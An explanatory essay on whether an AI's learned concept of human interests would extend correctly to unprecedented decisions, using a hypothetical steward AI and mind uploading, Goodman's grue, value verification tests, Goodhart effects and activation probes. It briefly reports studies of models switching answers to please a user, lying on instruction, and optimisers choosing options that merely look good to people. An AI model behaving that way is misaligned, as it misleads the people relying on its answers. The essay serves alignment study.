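# Whether an AI's concept of human interests would match ours in decisions without precedent

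## What a finding about an AI's values would have to cover

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act in ways that are good for people. One large branch, value alignment, tries to give AI systems human values, mostly through human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and training shifts the model towards the answers they prefer. Researchers do not agree on what success would look like. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, describes value alignment as an unstable process that no single mechanism is likely to settle and that needs regular monitoring throughout a system's life. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), research in the field rarely tries to define values.

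Values depend on concepts, so anyone who wants an AI to protect human interests relies on the AI's concept of human interests. Every concept has an extension, which is the set of cases it applies to, including cases nobody has considered yet. The extension of "chair", for example, includes chairs that no one has built. Two people can agree about every chair they have ever seen and still disagree about whether an odd new design is a chair.

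Similarly, an AI's concept of human interests might agree with the human one on every familiar case and differ from it on an unprecedented one. A familiar case is of a kind that people have met, judged and could include in a test. An unprecedented case has a feature that was absent from every case on which anyone compared people with the AI, or changes one that was the same in all of them. Machine-learning researchers call the range of cases a system learned from its training distribution, and describe an input from outside that range as "out of distribution".

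Researchers can study an AI's internals as well as its behaviour to find out whether its concept of human interests matches ours. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, and their activations, the numbers a network computes while processing an input, can carry traces of the concepts it uses. *BACH-V* (2026), for example, offers a toolkit for probing how large language models represent abstract human values. Such work might one day support a value certificate, a documented finding, based at least partly on a model's internals, that its values are good for people. No such certificate exists today. How much one would have to cover depends on the job people wanted to give the AI.

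### Stewards and assistants

An assistant that drafts letters or writes code mostly gets familiar kinds of requests, and a person usually checks the result and decides any strange cases. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues for aiming at roughly this sort of system, one that safely follows instructions. He contrasts it with what the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a "sovereign" AI, whose motives are so good that people could let it shape the future without keeping any power to correct it. Carlsmith suspects that a sovereign would be notably harder to build. He thinks safe instruction-following tolerates more error, much as a program that sorts cat pictures can be useful without matching human judgment on every picture.

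A steward AI falls somewhere between the two. It has the authority to make large decisions on a society's behalf, not only to advise, though people may keep the power to overrule it. Some of those decisions will have no precedent, because new technologies and institutions keep producing situations for which no rule exists. The steward's own large decisions would produce more of these situations by changing the world. More testing can't cover them all, because a test item needs a case that someone has thought of and an answer that people are ready to stand behind. There is also less room here for the errors Carlsmith tolerates, since a steward may decide a question once for everybody, while a cat classifier makes millions of small, separate judgments and a few bad ones do little harm.

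### Software minds for billions of people

Suppose a steward AI has authority over health and welfare policy for much of the world, and a consortium asks it for permission to scan the brain of any adult who agrees and run the result as a program. The program's operators could copy it, pause it, speed it up or restore it from a backup. Several billion people would be eligible. The steward can approve the plan, forbid it or set terms.

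The technology behind the proposal is whole brain emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a computational model that matches a brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail. Emulating a human brain is a long way off. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams for a small worm and for the adult fruit fly, and models of the worm reproduce some of its behaviours, but no method has yet captured the activity of any animal's whole brain at the level of single neurons and single spikes. Reconstructing one neuron cost an estimated 16,500 dollars for the original worm diagram and costs about 100 dollars in recent work on larval zebrafish. Even at the lower price, a human brain, with tens of billions of neurons, would cost trillions of dollars. The example is useful regardless of when the technology might arrive,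 because it shows where four ordinary words that usually apply together no longer do.

An ontology here means the set of kinds of things from which a mind builds its model of the world. The everyday human ontology contains persons, one to a body. Each body has always come with one stream of memories, one vote and one bearer of responsibility, so nobody has had to say which of these "person" stands for, but copying a mind would separate them. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) remark in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that an exact copy of a mind might be a new person or a further instance of the old one. Jonah Goldwater argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, in which case a person could have as many instances as a book has copies. He adds that leading theories of personal identity assume the opposite. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*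 (2025) raises the same puzzle about AI systems, including the case where one of the copies then undergoes a little extra training. A steward would need an answer before it could count voters. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) point out in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either modify one-person-one-vote or regulate the production of such minds.

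"Death" also combines harms that could occur separately. Anders Sandberg, who has written on the ethics of brain emulation, says in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that death is bad partly because it may involve suffering and always ends experience and identity permanently. An emulation could undergo only some of these harms. If someone destroys it on Tuesday and restores it from Monday's backup, it loses little more than a day of memory. The scan poses a harsher problem, because present methods of mapping a brain at the level of synapses destroy it; technicians fix the tissue chemically and cut it into ultrathin slices. Bostrom and Shulman hold that an emulation can constitute survival for the person emulated, like waking from a coma. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, researcher Caitlin Lienkaemper says she does not think she would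 be alive in a meaningful sense as thoughts on a computer, since she is her body as much as her thoughts. A steward that approved the scans would be approving a rescue if Bostrom and Shulman are right, but billions of deaths, with close copies left behind, if Lienkaemper is right.

We usually assume that the person who consents is the person affected, and that whoever asks for consent did not design that person's wishes. But suppose someone signs a consent form, and a week later a thousand copies of that person, who all remember signing, start work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests considering a ban on attempts to simulate living people without their consent, a rule that is clear for the first copy and much less clear for the thousandth. Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent is not a reliable safeguard where someone has engineered it, or where one unusually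 compliant individual can copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. They write of adapting existing rights to such cases. A reply to them, *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”*, calls that a substantial understatement. It argues that human ideas of rights and consent developed among animals whose evolved drives make them resent servitude, and that these ideas may not fit minds whose motives somebody selected.

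The whole finding would also depend on what "interests" means. A software mind doesn't need clean air, but it has a strong interest in backups. Less obviously, "interests" could mean feeling well, getting what one wants, or having a life with goods such as friendship and achievement in it. These go together often enough in human lives that a health ministry can usually avoid choosing among them. Shulman and Bostrom describe digital minds with preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a preference that at least fourteen stars exist. If interests are just satisfied preferences, such a mind's interests are already fully met. Operators might be able to edit an emulated person's preferences in the same way. A steward with that concept of interests could then serve billions of people with very few resources, by changing what they want.

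Today's language models were already trained on plenty of philosophy and science fiction about uploading, but those texts disagree with one another. Every case that people have actually settled involved people with one body and no backup, so no society has reached a judgment about copied minds that a tester could use as an answer key.

### Three ways for the decision to go wrong

The steward's concept might give a wrong answer where the human concept has a right one. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation from a simulation, which reproduces a system's outputs without their internal causes. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make one up. Suppose the consortium sells diary models as a budget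 option for the dying. Nearly everyone who understood the product would say that the customers are dead. But the steward might have learned a concept of survival closer to "someone goes on answering messages in the right voice", which matched the human concept while only living people could do that. It would then record the customers as alive.

The human concept of interests may not settle whether a person survives as a faithful emulation. Bostrom and Shulman say the person does, Lienkaemper doubts it, and more facts about the scan might not resolve their disagreement. If the question has no settled answer, the AI's concept has nothing to match, and whatever the steward decides will add to the human concept rather than just apply it. Surveys can expose a wrong answer, because people will agree with one another and disagree with the AI, but they will only find people divided when no answer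 exists.

An AI can also have the right concept and not act on it. Carlsmith notes that a system can know what "helpfulness" or "honesty" means without being motivated to be helpful or honest. He finds it somewhat reassuring that current models learn such concepts early in training, since this makes the concepts more likely to shape their motives. A complete value certificate would have to rule out this failure, which research on deception and hidden goals addresses. But an AI with flawless motives could still approve the diary models, or settle the emulation question in a way that people would regret. The question of extension is about these two failures, in which the AI's concept gives the wrong answer or no answer.

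### Why concepts come before values

In two papers, a group around Sunayana Rane at Princeton directly defends the idea that values can go wrong because of the concepts they depend on. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, argue that AI systems and people must align the concepts they use to understand the world before anyone can try to align their values. One of their examples is a young child who watches an adult pour the same amount of juice into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one, and still believes that the tall glass holds more. The child and the adult may find it hard to agree on a fair division even if both want equal shares.

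Such a gap can exist even when an AI and people use the same words. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word could mean a rabbit, a stage in a rabbit's life, or an undetached rabbit part, and everything the linguist sees fits all three. Rane and colleagues compare this with an image classifier that had learned to apply the label "wolf" to snow in the background of pictures.

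An earlier paper turns the claim into mathematics. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, start from inverse reinforcement learning, a method in which a program watches someone act and infers a reward function, a numerical stand-in for what that person values. Standard versions assume that the person plans with a correct picture of the world. Take Alice, who prefers a bakery to a fast-food place. The bakery stands in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building, and she does not know that the building is open. She buys her coffee at the fast-food place, and the program concludes that she likes it better. The remedy is to infer her values $R$ and her picture of the world $\tilde{T}$ together from her observed path $\zeta$:

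$$P(R, \tilde{T} \mid \zeta) \propto P(R, \tilde{T}) \times P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde{T})$$

The sign $\propto$ means "is proportional to". A combination of values and picture is more probable the more plausible it was to begin with and the better it explains the path Alice took.

Rane and colleagues also give a limit on how much worse a program can do on the real task, $T$, if it ignores the difference between the two pictures:

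$$\text{performance gap} \le \frac{\gamma\,|R|_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_{s,a}\lVert T(\cdot \mid s,a)-\tilde{T}(\cdot \mid s,a)\rVert_1$$

Here $|R|_{\max}$ is the largest reward at stake, and the last factor is the largest mismatch, over all states $s$ and actions $a$, between the world and the person's picture of it. The discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. The term $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ equals 90 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 9,900 at $\gamma = 0.99$. The bound is an upper limit, so the actual damage may be smaller, but the limit rises steeply for anything that plans far ahead, as a steward would.

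In simulated mazes built on Alice's problem, the standard program confidently inferred the wrong preference. The joint program inferred the right one, even though the simulated walker reached the preferred goal in only one of three mazes. Rane and colleagues then showed the same paths to 100 people. In this hard scenario, 70% inferred the preference correctly, compared with 98 or 99% in the three easier scenarios.

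The experiment is small, and its design favored the joint program. The researchers knew in advance which feature people might overlook and coded the two possible pictures by hand, which they say would be clearly insufficient in real settings. For software minds, nobody can list the possible pictures. The joint program also learns concepts and values at the same time, so "before" is best read as a claim about dependence, meaning that an error about concepts can be mistaken for a finding about values. The work does support that claim. In the later paper, Rane and colleagues propose using the understanding one could expect of a reasonable human as the standard, but that standard can't be applied where reasonable humans have not yet worked out what they mean.

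### What a judge would ask

A careful judge, asked to let a steward AI decide on the consortium's proposal because it held a value certificate, would want answers to these questions:

1. If the AI agrees with people on every familiar case, how much does that reveal about what its concept covers elsewhere?
2. Can researchers find the concept in the AI's activations, and does the thing they find there actually drive its decisions?
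3. When developers train values into a model, do those values carry over to kinds of cases that the training left out?
4. Is there good reason to expect that humans and AIs, learning about the same world, will arrive at the same concepts anyway?
5. What becomes of the AI's concern for persons if its picture of the world changes and no longer has persons in it?
6. Does the human concept have an answer in this case at all?
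7. If it has none, is there a sound way to extend it, and who should do the extending?
8. Given all that, which decisions may the AI make alone, and which must go back to people?

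## What agreement on familiar cases shows

Suppose testers ask the steward AI several thousand questions about human interests, and its answers all match the human ones. This rules out every concept that would have led it to answer any of those questions differently. It doesn't rule out the great many concepts that differ from ours only on other questions.

### Green emeralds and grue emeralds

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made up the word "grue" to show how little past agreement can settle. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue, so the evidence that all emeralds are green is equally evidence that all emeralds are grue. But an emerald first examined after that date will be green if the first claim is true and blue if the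 second is.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, the definition of "grue" has to mention a date only if one starts from a language with "green" and "blue", so the date doesn't show that the word is artificial. Goodman's companion word "bleen" swaps the two colours. People who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to define "green" as grue before the date and bleen afterwards, so the date would appear in their definition of our word. The two languages are exactly symmetrical, and no rule of grammar or logic determines which one is safe to predict with.

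Goodman's own solution was to prefer predictions that use words people have used for predictions before. "Green" has a long history of such use and "grue" has none. He called this history entrenchment. Entrenchment describes how people choose their concepts, but it doesn't prove that the choice is right.

Entrenchment helps rule out the stranger possibilities. Nobody has ever used a concept of a person that expires on a certain date, and a language model trained on human writing has probably picked up human habits here, whether or not minds have deeper reasons to converge on the same concepts. But entrenchment doesn't help much with software minds, because the rival concepts are all entrenched. People have always kept track of one another by their bodies and also by their memories and character, and in familiar cases they identify the same individuals either way.

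### Several theories for one set of facts

Philosophers of science call the general problem underdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* introduces it with a shopping example. If someone spent 10 dollars on apples at 1 dollar each and oranges at 2 dollars each, they can't have bought six oranges, but they may have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. More evidence narrows the possibilities but doesn't always reduce them to one. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and although each new point rules out infinitely many of those curves, infinitely many still remain.

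W. V. O. Quine, whose "gavagai" example came up earlier, went further. He held that theories can contradict each other and still agree with every possible observation, an idea he examined in *On empirically equivalent systems of the world* (1975). A standard example is that Newton's physics makes the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or drifting at a constant speed. The steward's case is milder because rival concepts of a person lead to different decisions about copied minds. An observer could eventually tell the concepts apart, but perhaps only once the steward has made such a decision.

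Quine also built on the physicist Pierre Duhem's point that nobody can test a hypothesis in isolation. Every prediction relies on background assumptions as well, so when it fails, the error could be in one of them rather than in the hypothesis. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and assumed an unknown planet was responsible, which turned out to be Neptune. They proposed another planet, Vulcan, to account for Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan doesn't exist, and Einstein's theory of gravity later explained the orbit.

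An AI's answer to a test question likewise depends on both its concept of interests and its beliefs about the facts. A wrong answer may come from a factual mistake, like Alice's ignorance of the unlocked building in the bakery example. A right answer may come from two mistakes that cancel out. An AI that cares too little about bodies but overestimates the danger of brain scans would refuse risky scans, as most people would. It would disagree with them only once it learned that the scans had become safe.

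Some philosophers think people make too much of underdetermination. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that a better instrument may later distinguish two theories that have the same observable consequences today, and that such theories needn't be equally credible, since one may follow from a broader theory that other evidence supports. Both arguments apply to AI. Reading a model's activations would be a new instrument, and a simple concept that accounts for the AI's answers in many fields is more credible than an elaborate one with an exception for emulations. So underdetermination means that confidence about new cases has to come partly from something other than the test record, such as a theory of how AIs learn concepts, but it gives no positive reason to suspect that the AI has a strange concept.

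### When a short test is enough

With strong enough assumptions, a few questions can settle the matter completely. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, set out to design a "driver's test" for values, which a person could give to any robot. They assume that the person and the robot each score a state of the world, $s$, by adding up features of it:

$$R(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + w_2\phi_2(s) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s)$$

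Each $\phi$ measures one feature, and its weight $w$ is how much that feature matters. The robot counts as exactly aligned if every course of action that is best by its own weights is also best by the person's weights.

For each situation, the test pairs an action that is best by the person's weights with one that isn't. Each row of a table, $\Delta$, records how much more of every feature the better action in a pair leads to over time. A robot with weights $w'$ passes if $\Delta w' > 0$, meaning its weights also favour the better action in every pair. Brown and colleagues prove that any robot that passes is exactly aligned in that environment.

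Verifying a robot may take very few questions. If the robot can report its score for any state, $k$ questions are enough for $k$ features, because each answer gives one equation in the $k$ unknown weights. If it can only compare two outcomes, the number can still be small. In one example, a small island has a goal square, open ground and water, and two comparisons are enough to verify any robot there. The robot should prefer going to the goal over wandering about, and crossing the ground over entering the water.

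The proof assumes that the robot is rational, meaning that it always picks the option it scores highest. Without this assumption, a tester who can only watch the robot act can never be certain, because a robot that acts at random might choose correctly every time by chance. The proof also requires the robot and the person to share the same features, which Brown and colleagues call their biggest assumption. They point out that the features can be very complex and that a neural network could learn them. They also tried approximate tests in a driving simulator. With preferences from simulated people, the best tests were 100% accurate, and one of them had only six questions. In a small pilot with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72%.

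One of their theorems gives a test with just two questions that covers infinitely many environments, provided the tester can build any environment and see everything the robot would do in it. The environments can differ in what actions are possible, what the actions lead to and how much the future counts, but they must all have the same set of possible states and the same human scores for them. The theorem therefore covers new cases only when they are new routes to states already in that set. A world where one person has become a thousand copies must be in the set, with a human score, before the guarantee applies.

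### A feature that never varies

A small example with made-up numbers shows what happens otherwise. Suppose an outcome for a person has three features: health, freedom, and whether the person keeps their own body. The last feature is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. People give health a weight of 2 and freedom a weight of 1, and the AI has learned both weights exactly. Its weight for keeping one's body is $w$.

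| Choice | Option A (health, freedom, body) | Option B (health, freedom, body) | A's score minus B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 3, 1, 1 | 1, 4, 1 | 4 − 3 + 0 = 1 |
| Test 2 | 2, 6, 1 | 3, 2, 1 | −2 + 4 + 0 = 2 |
| Brain scan (A) or no scan (B) | 6, 4, 0 | 3, 3, 1 | 6 + 1 − *w* = 7 − *w* |

In both tests the body feature is the same for both options, so it cancels out. The AI picks option A, as people do, whether $w$ is zero, ten or a million. Thousands more tests of this kind would give the same result. In the scan case the AI approves if $w$ is below 7 and refuses if it is above 7, and the tests don't show which side of 7 it is on. If people would give the body a weight of 10 after thinking it over, and the AI gives it 0, the AI agrees with people on every test but approves something they would reject in the scan case.

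In their proof, Brown and colleagues drop any feature that is always zero in the environment or always equals a fixed weighted sum of the others. This doesn't change the test's result for any robot in that environment, because the weights on the remaining features can account for the dropped feature's contribution. The dropped feature's weight starts to matter when the environment changes and the feature varies separately from the others.

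In the table, the testers could find $w$ by asking for scores instead of comparisons, since the AI's score for the first option is $7 + w$. They would need to know where the AI's scale starts, because they couldn't otherwise tell $w$ from a constant that the AI adds to every score. If the AI's feature is "has lost their body", which is 0 in every test, $w$ doesn't affect the scores either.

Any sensible set of tests would include deaths, so the body feature would vary, but only together with the memory feature, because in every familiar death the body and the stream of memories end at the same time. Such tests can show that an AI puts a total weight of 10 on the two features, but not how it divides that weight. An AI that puts it all on memories and an AI that puts it all on the body would both pass. Yet the first would treat a scan that destroys the brain and preserves the memories as harmless,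 while the second would treat it as a death.

Goodman found the same difficulty in the work of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap wanted to recover qualities such as colours only from information about which experiences partly resemble each other. He collected the largest groups in which every member resembles every other. Goodman noticed that if green only appears alongside black, the green group lies entirely inside the black one, so Carnap could not identify green by this method. Goodman called this the "constant companionship difficulty".

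A feature's weight is also hard to estimate when the feature varies only slightly. If people's answers contain random noise, the typical error in an estimated weight is about $\sigma/(s\sqrt{n})$, where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, $s$ is how much the feature varies independently of the others, and $n$ is the number of answers. With $n = 3{,}000$, $\sigma = 1$ and $s = 0.01$, the error is about 1.8, nearly as large as the weight on health.

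This is why the usual division into cases inside and outside the training distribution is too coarse. *Broadening the training set for alignment* gives the example of a network that learns to recognise forks from examples with three to five tines. A six-tined fork may match those examples in material, overall shape, lighting and viewing angle, and differ only in the number of tines, which is the feature that matters. The essay recommends training on more such edge cases, after thinking carefully about how the system should classify them. This is good advice for forks, but with copied people, most of the work is deciding what the right classification is.

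Testers also can't vary a feature that hasn't occurred to them. John Stuart Mill wrote, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that besides the rival hypotheses we know of, there are probably a thousand more that "our minds are unfitted to conceive", because nothing in our experience resembles them.

### What 3,000 correct answers are worth

If a system has no failures in $n$ independent cases, one can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A system that fails at rate $p$ gets through $n$ cases without failing with probability $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, since the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. So 3,000 cases without a failure give a bound of about 0.1%.

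An upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate is useful for an assistant whose work a person checks. It is less useful for a steward that makes a million routine decisions a year, because the steward could still make a thousand mistakes in that time. To lower the bound to one in a million, testers would need three million cases without a failure.

The cases also have to be independent. Three thousand rewordings of thirty scenarios count as closer to thirty cases, and the bound for thirty is about 10%. If developers correct the AI's failures and run the same questions again, a perfect score is much weaker evidence, because they have fitted the AI to those questions.

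Most importantly, the bound applies only to future cases from the same source as the tests. Suppose one case in 100,000 from that source involves copied minds, and the AI gets all of these wrong and every other case right. A test of 3,000 cases has a 97% chance of including no copied minds. The AI's overall failure rate is 0.001%, well within the bound, so the statistical claim is true even though the AI is always wrong about copied minds. If the AI then approves mass copying, such cases stop being rare and the bound no longer applies.

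### Picking the best of a million options

Test questions usually offer a few options that somebody else wrote. An AI steward that can set terms has far more to choose from. A licence for brain scanning with twenty yes-or-no conditions has 1,048,576 possible versions, and the AI could score them all and pick the one with the highest score. Small disagreements between its scores and ours then matter more, because a search for the highest score also tends to find options that the AI overrates.

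In a hypothetical example, the AI's scores for a set of options and our own both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), with a correlation of 0.9. If the AI picks the option it scores highest out of a million, that option's score is on average 4.86 standard deviations above the mean. Its value to us is on average 0.9 times that, or 4.38 standard deviations above the mean. This is a good result, about as good as choosing our own favourite from 100,000 options, which nobody has time to do.

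If the correlation is 0.2 in a new setting, the AI's favourite is worth on average 0.97 standard deviations more to us than a typical option, and about one time in six it is worth less. People would do slightly better, at 1.03, by choosing their favourite from four random options.

The correlation can fall this far without any change in the AI. In the three-feature example, people's weights were 2, 1 and 10, and the AI's were 2, 1 and 0. As long as the body feature stays fixed, the two sets of scores have a correlation of 1. If all three features vary independently and by equal amounts, the correlation drops to $5/(\sqrt{105}\times\sqrt{5})$, or about 0.22.

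So far, though, the AI's favourite has still been better than average. Whether this holds under stronger selection depends on how often very large errors occur. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the AI's score as the true value $V$ plus an error $X$ that is independent of it. Their title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, then under some further technical conditions:

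$$\lim_{t\to\infty} E[V \mid V + X \ge t] = E[V]$$

If the errors in the scores are heavy-tailed and we accept only options that score above a threshold $t$, the average true value of the accepted options approaches that of an option picked at random as $t$ rises. Intuitively, when a heavy-tailed quantity contributes to a very large total, it usually accounts for nearly all of it, so an extremely high score is evidence of a very large error. If the errors have sufficiently light tails, the average true value instead keeps rising with the threshold, provided that true value has no upper limit.

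Suppose an AI overrates one option in 10,000 by anywhere from ten to ten thousand standard deviations and scores the rest exactly as we would. A test of 3,000 options has a 74% chance of including none that it overrates. A search through a million options will find about a hundred, and the AI will pick the one it overrates most, which is worth no more to us on average than an option chosen at random. If the same AI chose among only ten options, it would encounter one of its errors about once in a thousand choices. A perfect test record can therefore be good evidence that an AI will choose well among a few options, but poor evidence that the same AI will choose well when it searches through a great many.

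When developers train a language model on human feedback, they usually try to limit this kind of problem by adding a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty doesn't guarantee safety if the errors in the scores are heavy-tailed. A model can then be no more useful than before and still get enormous scores, with almost no drift, by occasionally producing a wildly overrated answer.

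To see whether real errors are heavy-tailed, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores from two fairly small reward models, which are programs that predict how people would rate a text. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for texts with extreme scores and found no scores large enough to cause the problem. This is mildly reassuring about ordinary text, but it doesn't show what happens in a new setting, where the errors may have a different source.

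Light-tailed errors don't ensure that harder selection finds better options if the errors depend on an option's true value, which Kwa and colleagues think they do in practice. In one of their examples, the scores are exactly right for very good and very bad options but noisy for middling ones, so the highest scores go to middling options and harder selection never finds better ones. A steward might have this problem if it judged familiar policies accurately and strange ones erratically.

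### What people value and what they can see

All these calculations assume that the human answers are correct. The alignment researcher John Wentworth questions this in *The Pointers Problem*. People care about many things they can't observe, such as whether a stranger on the other side of the world is happy. These are latent variables in a person's model of the world, which the person infers from what they see, so a test can only record people's estimates of them.

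In Wentworth's example, a person ranks possible worlds for an AI by looking at pictures of them. In one world, the pictures don't show a genocide that is happening in an obscure country, so the person ranks that world as highly as the others. In another, the person notices mass graves in a news photograph and ranks the world low. The AI may infer that people want mass killings to stay out of the news, because that concept fits every ranking as well as "people don't want mass killings" does.

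The diary models from the consortium's proposal would raise the same difficulty. A family can judge whether the messages sound like their grandmother, but they can't tell whether anybody is having the experiences the messages describe. Their ratings therefore couldn't correct a steward that had learned the wrong concept of survival.

Wentworth argues that the gap would remain even if people were perfect reasoners. They would still act on their estimates, and their choices would not show how much they value things those choices never affect. De Font-Reaulx argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that people care about much more than their actions can show, and calls an AI's task of predicting the rest from a limited sample the value generalization problem.

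Asking people directly about the AI's proposed actions requires them to predict what the actions would lead to, and some actions may not fit into their picture of the world at all. Wentworth suggests that genetic engineering might have been like this for premodern thinkers.

Strong selection also makes this problem worse. A follow-up post, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, points out that an AI choosing with even a perfect model of how people evaluate options would pick options that look good to people, and those may not be good. If the steward searched the million versions of the scanning licence for the one people would approve of most, it would have no reason to avoid a version whose harms they couldn't see.

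## Reading the concept inside a model

An AI's internal computations, as well as its answers, are evidence about its concept of human interests. Two AIs can give the same answer to every question but compute it differently. One might represent a person's body and memories separately, even if no test case has ever separated the two. The standard tool for detecting such differences is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read a concept from a model's activations.

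### How researchers build and test a probe

Someone looking for a concept of harm in a language model would start with pairs of sentences that are alike except for the harm, such as "The nurse brought his medicine" and "The nurse hid his medicine". The model processes each sentence, and the researcher records the activations at one layer, which is one stage in the network's computation. In a large model this gives a list of several thousand numbers, $h$, for each sentence. The researcher then looks for weights, $w$, that make this sum high for harmful sentences and low for harmless ones:

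$$w \cdot h = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_nh_n$$

The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. The simplest way to get such a direction is to subtract the average activations for the harmless sentences from the average for the harmful ones.

The researcher then tests the probe on pairs not used to fit it. Researchers often report the result as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a random harmful sentence above a random harmless one. An AUROC of 1 means the probe ranks every such pair correctly, 0.5 means it does no better than chance, and below 0.5 means it ranks most pairs backwards.

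A high AUROC shows that something in the activations distinguishes the two sets of sentences. In the nurse example, it might be harm or secrecy. Trying the probe on different kinds of harm, such as pollution or neglect, helps to tell these apart. The last step, called steering, is to change the activations while the model is running, usually by adding a multiple of the direction to them, and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. This step is needed because a network can carry information that its answers never depend on.

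Probes have the same trouble with body and memory as the test questions did. Suppose two networks each have one activation for "the body is alive" and another for "the memories continue". For living people, the body activation is 1 and the memory activation is 4 in network A, and the values are reversed in network B. Both activations are 0 for the dead. Subtracting the average activations for the dead from those for the living gives A's probe the weights 1 and 4, and B's probe the weights 4 and 1.

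| | Living person | Dead person | Person after a destructive scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe score, network A | 17 | 0 | 16 |
| Probe score, network B | 17 | 0 | 1 |

Both probes classify familiar cases perfectly. If a scan destroys someone's body but keeps their memories, A's probe gives that person nearly the same score as a living person, while B's probe gives them nearly the same score as a dead one. The difference in scores comes entirely from how strongly each network stores the two signals. It doesn't show which signal either network uses to make decisions.

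### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Truth is a good subject for testing these methods because people can check the results against known answers. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) collected true and false statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. The ethical statements described everyday acts that people generally agree about, such as telling a jury the correct information. In Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, a probe fitted to any one of the five kinds of statement also worked well on the others.

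They then tested the truth probes on two kinds of lying. For the first, they asked the model science and mathematics questions to learn its normal answers. They asked again with a note in which the user claimed expertise and stated a preferred answer, and counted it as a lie when the model switched to that answer. For the second, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expected false statements, so they counted the true ones as lies. The truth probes scored an AUROC of about 0.55 on both kinds. A probe fitted to the second kind scored about 0.28 on ordinary truths, which means it ranked most pairs backwards.

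When Ying and colleagues fitted a single probe to all the kinds of truth together, it did well on every one. The activations contained a shared direction that the narrower probes had missed, so those probes' failures didn't show that the model has several unrelated notions of truth. A probe's failure on new cases is therefore weak evidence that the model's own concept fails there.

Pushing the model's activations along a direction specific to one kind of truth raised its confidence in correct answers, but pushing them along the shared direction made its answers slightly worse. Ying and colleagues suggest that the shared direction may play no part in making the model's outputs truthful. If "human interests" worked the same way, an inspector could find a direction that tracks them in every field of policy without finding what the steward's decisions depend on.

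The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant also affected the results. Before the original Llama-3.3-70B received this training, probes fitted to ordinary truths detected the switched answers with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.62 afterwards. An inspector would need to check a probe again whenever developers trained the model further.

### Predicting whether a probe will carry over

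Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, give a formula for how well a probe transfers. Their example is a network that sees red and blue squares and circles. A researcher fits a probe for shape using only the red ones and then tries it on the blue ones. The probability of a mistake is approximately

$$P_{\text{error}} \approx \Phi\left(-\frac{\lVert u_{\text{blue}}\rVert}{2\sigma_{\text{blue}}}\,\alpha\right)$$

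Here $u_{\text{blue}}$ is the difference between the average activations for blue squares and blue circles, $\sigma_{\text{blue}}$ is the spread of the blue examples along the probe's direction, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The important term is $\alpha$, which measures how closely the shape direction for blue objects lines up with the one for red objects. It is 1 if the directions are parallel and 0 if they are perpendicular.

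If the fraction in the formula equals 3, the probe misclassifies about 0.1% of blue objects when $\alpha$ is 1, about 7% when $\alpha$ is 0.5, and about 27% when $\alpha$ is 0.2. When $\alpha$ is 0, it does no better than chance on them. Its error rate on red objects would be the same in all four cases.

Yang and colleagues also show that, in a very simple network, $\alpha$ at the end of training depends on how much the effect of shape varies with colour, both in the network's inputs and in the outputs it learns to produce. If the effect is the same for every colour in either the inputs or the outputs, the two directions end up parallel. This gives some reason for optimism about concepts that people apply the same way everywhere. But their network was trained on all four combinations, and only the probe was trained without the blue ones. A steward trained before anyone had copied a mind would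 have read about copies only in fiction and philosophy.

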